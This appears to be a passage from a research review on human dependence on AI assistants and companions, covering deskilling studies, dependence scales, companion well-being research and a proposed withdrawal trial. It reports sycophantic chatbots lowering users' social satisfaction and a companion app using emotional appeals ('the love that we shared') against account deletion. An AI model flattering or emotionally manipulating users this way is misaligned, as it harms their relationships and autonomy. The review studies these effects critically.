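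Organizations could also interrupt AI deliberately. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes making an AI tool give worse answers for a while and checking whether users follow advice that is worse than their own judgment. Such a drill would test for overreliance, but the organization would have to turn the tool off to find out how well people work without it.

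### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that directly tested unaided skill in 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, a randomly chosen group worked on 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and the group faced three more problems alone. The control group had no AI throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on correct answers.

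The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension. The table gives the results for the final three problems, which both groups had to solve without AI.

| Task | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
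| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by copying answers. This removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead decided whom to exclude using a test everyone took before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

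In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the control group.

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these results do not establish that answers do harm and hints do not. The 12 percent who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent of the fraction problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked for hints, even though the groups' scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly.

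Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey by assigning students to different versions of a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot interface did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without access, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. This is stronger evidence that the design of the help matters, although the hint version also contained material prepared by teachers.

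Neither experiment shows that people lost a skill they already had. The control group in Liu's study had just practised on a dozen problems, while many in the AI group had copied answers, so the AI group may have learned less. People may also have skipped problems in reaction to suddenly losing the chatbot. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. They tested people only minutes after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

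These results matter most for people who are still learning. An accountant who mastered fractions 30 years ago would lose less skill by skipping a practice session. Grace Liu said in Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* that people may get the right answer in the moment but become less capable of working independently.

### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

Researchers often cite a study of endoscopists as evidence that an established skill can fade. These doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera. During a colonoscopy, they look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

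*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study analyzed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before or after its introduction. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

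Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 percent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study had no control group of centers without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes, longer-term trends or differences between patients could also explain the result. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a real decline.

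A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
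|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but most of their apparent lasting gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of the seven, all with fairly low detection rates, performed few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The group also had more than a year of additional practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

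The results for experienced doctors are easier to compare with the Polish ones, but they do not rule out a loss. The confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. AI did not improve these doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may not have relied on it much.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who are used to seeing marks on the screen may search less carefully on a day without them, then return to their old way of searching once the AI is gone for good. If so, the Polish study found a change in how doctors worked, which could be dangerous in a short outage but might fade if the AI were permanently withdrawn.

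AI may also help people learn a skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

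## Questionnaires and trials that assign people to use AI

Researchers can also study dependence without taking anyone's chatbot away, by surveying users or by giving people a chatbot and measuring what changes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Those with a warm, friendly version found it less engaging over time but felt sadder when conversations ended. The warm version had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health compared with a colder one.

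### From addiction scales to chatbot scales

Most dependence questionnaires borrow from research on other addictions. A researcher starts with a list of symptoms, writes matching statements about chatbots, and asks people how far they agree. The psychologist Mark Griffiths drew up a widely used list of six symptoms, which *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies to chatbots. The last column of the table gives an invented, harmless reason why a translator who uses an assistant all day might report each symptom.

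| Symptom | Meaning | Harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | She plans her day around the assistant because every job involves it |
| Tolerance | She needs more of it for the same effect | She keeps finding new uses for it |
| Mood change | She uses it to change how she feels | She is relieved when it finds a mistake before her client does |
| Relapse | She tries to cut down and fails | She works without it for a week, falls behind and goes back |
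| Withdrawal | She feels bad when she has to stop | It goes down the night before a deadline |
| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of her life | A big contract keeps her working with it in the evenings |

One published questionnaire item reads, "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available." A short-sighted person could say the same about glasses without being addicted to them. Need alone would not meet the international criteria for gaming disorder, which require that people have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continued despite the harm, typically for a year.

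*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on the criteria for substance use disorders. It warns against calling intensive or habitual use an addiction without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control.

### People who call themselves dependent

In the summer of 2025, Milton and colleagues asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots, and 74 said they did. But these 74 scored on the "disagree" side overall on the existing dependence scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median answer was 2.5 to a statement about always needing chatbots to be available, and 1 to a statement about being unable to bear losing access.

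People who felt more dependent tended to agree more with several of the scales' items, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. But participants described dependence mostly as turning to a chatbot constantly, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotions. One participant felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for reasons related to companionship, so questions about unbearable loss may have been wrong for this group.

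People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not clearly differ. Milton and colleagues note that laws on AI companions treat long sessions as the warning sign.

People's own judgments can also be wrong. A student who thinks of AI help as cheating may call herself dependent after very little use, while someone who has lost control of their use may deny it. The researchers did not take anyone's chatbot away, so the study cannot show whether the scales or the participants' own judgments better predicted who would struggle without one.

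### Three types of addiction on Reddit

Shen and colleagues started with people who were already worried about their use. They analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums and identified three types of addiction:

- **Escapist roleplay:** people lose themselves in fictional scenes.
- **Pseudosocial companion:** the chatbot takes the place of a friend or partner.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole:** people cannot stop asking questions.

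In all three, users can get exactly what they want with little effort, which the researchers compare to having a genie. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that they also suspect some design choices make quitting harder. In 2025, for example, Character.AI warned users who were about to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Posters reported relapses and conflicts with the rest of their lives, both of which are on Griffiths's list. The posts match the list partly because the researchers chose forums and search terms by looking for posts that fitted definitions of behavioral addiction. The posts are good evidence that some people have serious trouble stopping, but they cannot show how common this is. The researchers describe such cases as relatively rare.

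The three types also show why addiction and attachment need separate measures. Someone can spend every night role-playing with a different character without becoming attached to any of them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as attachment. Psychologists usually look for four signs: a person seeks someone's company, turns to them for comfort, suffers when separated from them, and draws confidence from them in the rest of life. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies these signs to AI companions but describes the evidence for the last one as the most tentative.

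### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI.

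The surveys measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, meaning feeling distressed when separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people assigned to use voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to use text. A later revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The revised conclusion is safer because the earlier estimates adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which the assignment itself had changed. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Comparing people who used each for six minutes therefore matches average voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the benefit of randomization.

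People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how long each person used ChatGPT. For example, a woman whose partner moves out in the second week may talk to the chatbot more because she is lonely.

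Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether it or something else, such as the season, caused the changes.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something and wanting it. Smokers may crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with an AI that tries to build a relationship with its user.

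The researchers varied the AI's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it generates text. Adding the pattern made the replies of Meta's Llama model include jokes, claims of having feelings and expressions of interest in the user. Subtracting it made the replies formal and distant. Each participant was given one of five strengths, from −1 to +1. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

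In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly faster with the warm ones. People who had talked to a warm version were more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

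These results fit the idea that wanting and liking can diverge, but the changes were small. Engagement ratings for the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over the month. Sadness increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have reflected ordinary sadness at a goodbye more than a growing craving. Nobody offered them a different chatbot instead, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have missed this one in particular.

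The researchers report that 23 percent of participants showed signs of developing dependency, because their sadness rose while their liking fell. Among all participants, 68 percent had rising sadness and 41 percent had falling liking. If the two trends were unrelated, 28 percent would show both, so the combination was less common than expected by chance.

The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When people talked to a warm version and also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

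At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were half as high in a separate group that had talked to it only once, a month earlier. This suggests that the goodbyes reflected more than politeness, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, so making models somewhat warmer could increase both.

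### Chatbots that always agree

A chatbot could also affect people's relationships by making their friends seem worse in comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

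People with the agreeable AI ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew, which may explain their lower satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to an agreeable AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

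The trial also had a group without AI, but the reported effect on satisfaction compares the agreeable AI with the neutral one. It shows that agreeableness lowered satisfaction, not that people would be better off without a chatbot. The researchers also chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which made a large difference more likely.

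Letting people choose a version may not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 55 percent most wanted to keep using the agreeable one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to and they felt it understood them, rather than for more useful advice.

### People who already have companions

Studies of existing companion users cover the people most likely to be attached, but they don't randomly assign people to use AI. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 12 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 percent described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

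People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, but people who used chatbots more intensively in general reported higher well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so they may have been lonely before they started using chatbots this way.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the study's regressions, the association between intense use and higher well-being was stronger among people with smaller social networks. The association between companionship and lower well-being did not depend on network size. The Stanford HAI article instead links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being.

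In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. In the researchers' model, reduced contact accounts for most of the link with well-being. However, they measured engagement, contact and well-being in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. The links were also weak, and the people who answered twice may not be typical.

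*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit histories instead of surveys. It compared 1,984 Replika users with similar people who posted about ChatGPT and competing chatbots, about voice assistants, or about no AI. After the Replika users first posted in a Replika forum, their language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased relative to all three groups. The estimated difference for loneliness ranged from 63 to 106 percent.

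The method cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. A divorce, for example, might lead a man both to start posting about Replika and to write more about loneliness. The researchers also selected users from forum posts that began in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play, so some of the distress may have been grief over that change.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

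Giving people a chatbot shows how dependence might start, and taking one away shows what established users lose. If the effects were simple, the two kinds of trial would mirror each other. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely without AI, so people who start using it should become lonelier. The evidence on that is mixed:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and different topics | No significant effect on loneliness |
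| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI | No clear effect on social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable or neutral AI | Less satisfaction with social life, same time with others |
| Zhang and colleagues, follow-up | More or less engaged users | Less time with people in person |
| Yuan and colleagues | Replika users or similar Reddit users | More language about loneliness |

Other experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite causal evidence from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week trial in which people with a chatbot became less lonely than people who got nothing. But among the first-semester students in the UBC study, a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal entry. Lonely people may benefit from any daily activity they are offered,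 so comparing a chatbot with nothing probably overstates its benefit.

The studies agree more on other outcomes. Neither removing AI nor changing its personality clearly affected general mood. Satisfaction with social life rose when Zhao's participants gave up AI and was lower when Ibrahim's participants had an agreeable AI.

The amount of use may explain some of the disagreement. Fang's participants averaged about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over four weeks, or about five minutes a day, which may be too little to displace a conversation with a coworker. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who used it for at least 15 minutes a day, and most had built it into their work.

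What the chatbot replaces also matters. An office worker who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet may miss a conversation with a coworker, while someone who talks to a companion chatbot at four in the morning may have nobody else to talk to.

An AI companion's effect on loneliness can change over time, even for the same person. A student who has just moved to a new city and knows nobody may feel less lonely with a companion in October. By April she has classmates she could call, but she spends her evenings in the app instead. She could therefore become less lonely both in a trial that gave her the companion in October and in one that took it away in April.

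## How a trial for companions and work assistants could be built

The trial by Zhao and colleagues left open whether people miss one particular assistant, and whether going without AI is easier when friends and colleagues do the same. The four-arm trial proposed below, which nobody has run, could address both questions. To detect effects as small as the one on loneliness, it would need about 800 people per arm and about $389,000 in payments for giving up AI.

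### The proposed protocol

The four arms are:

- **One day:** participants go without AI for one day, then use it as usual. They are the control group.
- **No AI:** participants go four weeks without any AI assistant while the people around them keep theirs.
- **Substitute:** participants go four weeks without their usual product but get a free subscription to a competing one.
- **Group:** a whole work team or group of friends goes four weeks without AI together.

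The trial would run as follows:

1. The researchers recruit existing groups of at least four people who regularly use AI. Everyone agrees in advance to accept any of the four arms for $40 a week, so that the arms contain similar people.
2. For two weeks, participants use AI as usual while the researchers record their use, survey them and test what they can do unaided.
3. Everyone goes without AI for a day. As in the 2018 Facebook trial, anyone who finds this too much trouble can leave before learning their arm.
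4. The researchers draw lots. Some groups stop together. In each of the other groups, three randomly chosen members enter the one-day, no-AI and substitute arms, one in each, and the rest carry on as usual.
5. Participants earn $5.71 for each day they comply. Everyone, including the control group, also gets $40 for finishing the last survey, because Zhao's control group had little reason to stay and lost more people.
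6. After four weeks, the researchers ask everyone which assistant, if any, they want to use from then on, and help them set it up. They then track use for another eight weeks.

Participants need to be established users. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. In a survey four weeks later, only 22 percent of the chatbot group said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group. A companion that researchers hand out may never become a habit, so they would learn little from taking it away.

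### What each comparison shows

Suppose that after four weeks, distress averages 20 points out of 100 in the one-day arm, 32 in the substitute arm, 40 in the no-AI arm and 35 in the group arm. These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparisons work:

- **Attachment to one product:** the substitute arm is 12 points more distressed than the one-day arm, although both have an AI assistant.
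- **Dependence on AI in general:** the no-AI arm is 8 points more distressed than the substitute arm. This is the part of the loss that another assistant can prevent.
- **Pressure from other people's use:** the no-AI arm is 5 points more distressed than the group arm, although neither has AI.

The 12 points could include more than attachment. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching to a new AI is hard on users because they lose the old one's memory of them and have to teach the new one their preferences. The argument is theoretical, but the trial could test it by letting a random half of the substitute arm give the new AI a summary of their old conversations. If that half is much less distressed than the other, lost memory explains part of the 12 points. The substitute should also be a paid version of a good product, or the comparison will mostly show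 that people dislike a worse assistant.

Many people already have a substitute. In a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US users, four in five had tried a second assistant and about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). For these people, the researchers would have to block the assistant each participant uses most and provide one that participant has not used. Otherwise, participants in the substitute arm would lose very little.

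### Why a whole group has to stop

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) distinguishes the effect of one person quitting from that of everyone quitting. Someone who gives up cigarettes in a badly ventilated building full of smokers still breathes their smoke. Similarly, a teenager who leaves social media may still see posts on her friends' phones, pick up their anxiety or miss out on their plans.

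Let Y(1, 0) be a person's outcome if she stops and the others continue, Y(1, 1) her outcome if everyone stops, and Y(0, 0) her outcome if nobody does. The two effects are then:

Stopping alone: Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

Stopping together: Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The difference between them is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which is the comparison between the group arm and the no-AI arm.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such spillovers generally make individual trials underestimate the effects of social media. With work assistants, they could lead to underestimates or overestimates. A programmer who stops alone can ask a colleague to run his question through her assistant, so he loses less than he would if the whole team stopped. But he may also look slow next to colleagues who still have AI, which would not happen if they had all stopped.

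*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a Facebook test of new buttons for replying to Stories, short posts that users share with friends. When the company randomized individual viewers, it found no effect on the people who made the Stories, because each of them got replies from viewers with the old buttons and with the new ones. To look for an effect on them, the company ran a second experiment that randomized clusters of connected users as well as individuals.

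A British trial is trying this with teenagers and social media. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), researchers in Bradford plan to randomize 30 to 36 school year groups, with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9 pm to 7 am. Pupils in the other half will install the same app, but it will only record their use. The study is due to finish in May 2027. Every school will have year groups in both arms, so pupils with restricted access may still be affected by the social media use of friends or siblings in unrestricted year groups.

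A small group, such as four friends, would be easier to recruit for an AI trial than a whole school year. But its members would also have friends outside the group who still use AI, so the trial would measure only part of what happens when everyone stops.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

The closest precedent for the substitute arm is a web search experiment. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) offered Google users money, usually $10, to make Microsoft's Bing their main search engine for two weeks. Of those offered $10, 58 percent switched. After the two weeks, they asked everyone to choose a search engine again, without payment, and 33 percent of those who had switched kept Bing.

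Two months after the start, Bing's share of searches was 22 percent among Google users whom the researchers had offered money to switch, including those who turned it down, and 2.5 percent among Google users whom they had only asked to choose a search engine. Of the people who kept Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

People who have never tried a substitute may demand too much money to give up their usual product. In the AI trial, participants in the substitute arm could name a price for losing their usual assistant both before and after trying the new one. If their price falls because the new assistant was good, they were less dependent on the old one than they thought.

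The experiment also shows why the protocol ends with a choice. The researchers paid another group of Google users to switch to Bing for two days and then did not prompt them to choose again. Bing's share in this group settled at about 40 percent, far higher than in the group that had to choose again after two weeks. Asked why they still used Bing, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. In an AI trial without a final choice, researchers could mistake this inertia for a new preference.

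Search engines are an easy case because few people are fond of one and a new one works immediately. Companion users would probably be much less likely to stay with a substitute. The share who stay could be a useful measure of attachment if the substitute is about as good.

### What to measure

| Measure | Part of dependence | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Price for four more weeks without AI, before and after the break | Value; a fall suggests that people misjudged life without AI | The first payment may shape what seems like a fair price |
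| Use after the payments end | Habit | People may have learned something, regained a skill or postponed work |
| Demand for a tool that limits use | Self-control problems that people know about | People may want to look disciplined |
| Predicted use compared with actual use | Self-control problems that people do not foresee | An unexpectedly busy month |
| Distress, reported daily | Attachment, if it persists with a substitute | Deadlines and other troubles; people may skip the survey on their worst days |
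| Scores on tasks done without AI | Lost skill | Practice from repeating the tests |

The researchers would use the BDM mechanism to elicit prices and carry out a few of the deals, so that people have a reason to answer carefully. They should ask each person for two prices, one for giving up all AI and one for giving up only the usual product. No survey described so far has asked the same users for both. If a woman wants $60 to give up all AI for four weeks and $50 to give up only her companion app, other assistants are poor replacements for it. If she wants only $5 to give up the app, other assistants are good replacements.

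Measuring distress requires a new question, because Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness when conversations ended, and people who have given up AI aren't having those conversations. The daily survey could instead ask how much they missed having an assistant and whether they missed a particular one.

Asking people in advance how they expect to feel would also help. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) used statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", and asked whether people could see themselves becoming restless or irritable if they were not allowed to use it. Comparing these predictions with the daily surveys would show whether such questionnaires identify the people who struggle during a break. If they do, researchers could sometimes use a questionnaire instead of taking anyone's companion away.

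To measure lost skill, both the no-AI group and the control group would do tasks from their own work without AI at the start and again after four weeks, using a different version of the test each time. Comparing the groups would account for improvement from practice. If the no-AI group improves more, its members have regained some skill or become more willing to persevere. Their improvement is only a rough guide to how much skill they had lost, because some lost skill may take longer than four weeks to return and some of the improvement may be new skill.

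### Adapting the trial for companions

A companion trial should pause the relationship and never delete the character. Researchers cannot undo the harm if they delete a character that the user turns out to need. They could still learn about deletion by following people who had already decided to delete their companion.

A pause may feel different from a permanent loss. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analyzed Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions, reading about 800 closely. Users who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. One person kept feeding old conversations into a chatbot to revive a character, calling it a "cyclical sequence of pain". Users who had chosen to end the relationship seemed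 to find more closure. These are patterns in what people chose to post, so they do not show that reversibility makes it harder to move on.

A four-week pause could be easier for users than a shutdown because the character will return, or harder in some ways because they keep waiting for it. A fixed end date might make the wait easier. The results would still be weak evidence of how users would feel after six months without any prospect of getting the character back.

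Before the pause, the researchers should save a copy of the character's settings and conversations, with the participant's permission, and get the provider to agree not to change the character until the pause ends. If the provider updates the model during the pause, participants could return to a character they do not recognize. The researchers would also have to tell participants that a saved copy may not behave the same on another service.

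The substitute arm needs a rule about copying characters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that many users think of their companion as separate from the company's software. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." If such a user rebuilds her character on the substitute app, she has lost the product but not the companion. The researchers could ask half of the substitute arm to start with a new character and help the other half move the old one. More distress among those who start over would suggest attachment to the character rather than to the app. The researchers should record any attempts to rebuild a character against the rules, but not punish them.

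Some participants could cut down gradually, for example to half their usual time in the first week and a quarter in the second, before four weeks without the companion. Randomizing people between a gradual and a sudden stop would show whether tapering reduces distress. Both groups should go without the companion for the same four weeks, or the gradual group may report less distress only because they gave up less use.

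The greatest danger is that someone loses their main source of support during a crisis. Before enrollment, the researchers should screen for suicide risk, have a clinician follow up on any worrying answers, and exclude people who are at high risk or rely on the companion when they feel suicidal. During the trial, a trained person should read the daily answers and contact anyone who seems in danger. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if distress rises too far.

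These precautions limit what the trial can show. It would exclude some of the people whom a sudden shutdown could hurt most, and attention from staff may make participants feel better. Finding little distress on average would therefore not show that it is safe to shut down a companion app without warning.

Participants also need the right to resume use at any time. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people received the $80 bonus only if they complied. Under that rule, someone desperate on day 20 of a four-week trial would have to choose between her companion and $160. Paying by the day lets her keep what she has earned. More people will then go back early, but the day they return is useful evidence, and the researchers can still analyze everyone by assigned arm.

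The trial should include only adults. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who found it hard to quit Character.AI, including one who felt they had "abandoned" the characters. Adults may feel the same guilt. The researchers could let participants tell the character about the break and say goodbye. This would take little effort, but it might make the parting more emotional.

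The group arm makes less sense for companions, because many people use them in private, and someone whose friends do not have one gains nothing from a group deactivation. A companion trial could leave this arm out, which would also avoid revealing to friends that a participant has an AI partner.

Even with these safeguards, researchers would be paying people to give up something that comforts them, and $160 is harder to refuse for someone who is short of money. The case for a trial is that companies already withdraw companions without screening, support or a way to regain access, and a small trial with volunteers could show which of these protections help. An ethics committee has approved temporary removal even for children in the Bradford trial, whose listed risks include losing social support and being left out or bullied.

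### Adapting the trial for work

For work assistants, the researchers would randomize teams. Both the employer and each worker would have to consent, and managers should not learn who refused or how anyone scored on the unaided tasks. Otherwise workers may agree to take part because they fear looking dependent on AI, or try to do badly without it so they can keep it.

If the trial accepts only unanimous teams, one refusal could exclude a whole team, and the trial may end up with the teams that use AI least. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a team when most of its members agree, let the others keep their AI, and count the whole team as part of the group arm. This would make the measured effect somewhat smaller.

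AI is also becoming harder to block. Zhao's browser extension blocked AI websites, but a worker may also have AI in her email, word processor and code editor. An employer can often turn these features off centrally, which a browser extension cannot do. The researchers would need a clear rule about what counts as AI. They might switch off anything that writes, summarizes or codes, but leave spam filters and spell checkers alone.

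A trial through employers would reach people whom consumer trials tend to miss. Zou found that 28 percent of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot were personal, and employers or schools provided the rest. The Bing researchers suspect that their own participants did not sign up on computers managed by an employer.

The weekly $40 goes to the worker and does not cover the employer's loss. If an assistant saves each person five hours a week, worth $50 an hour, a team of eight loses $8,000 worth of time over four weeks. An employer who bears this loss may offer only teams with little to do, just as developers in METR's study held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI. The researchers could compensate employers or choose start dates at random from the whole year. They should also agree beforehand on which work is exempt, such as fixing a security hole or answering an urgent call from a patient.

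AI agents that run unattended need separate rules, because a programmer who stops typing to his assistant but leaves an agent testing code every night is still using AI. Before the draw, each team would list its agents, what they do and who could take over. Agents would keep running if stopping them could endanger people or systems, and the researchers would record them as exceptions. The team would hand over the other agents' work and turn those agents off.

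The trial should measure how long a team needs before it can switch off its agents. One team might do it in an hour, while another might need two weeks because nobody remembers how to do the monthly billing. A trial that starts counting only when the agents are off would miss this difference. The trial should also record the work that piles up, since a team that postpones everything until week five may look as if it managed well.

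### How many people, and how much money

The number of people needed in each arm depends on the smallest effect, d, that the trial should be able to detect, measured in standard deviations:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of finding the effect if it exists. n is about 175 for an effect of 0.3 and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1, because an effect one third the size needs nine times as many people.

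Adjusting for participants' answers from before the trial reduces the required sample size. If baseline scores correlate with later scores at r, the researchers can multiply n by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, they would multiply by 0.51, which reduces 1,570 to about 800.

Four weeks at $40 cost $160 per person, and one day costs $5.71. The payments for giving up AI would therefore be:

| Smallest effect to detect | Correlation with baseline | People per arm | Payments for all four arms |
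|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Not used | 175 | $85,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 90 | $44,000 |
| 0.1 | Not used | 1,570 | $763,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 800 | $389,000 |

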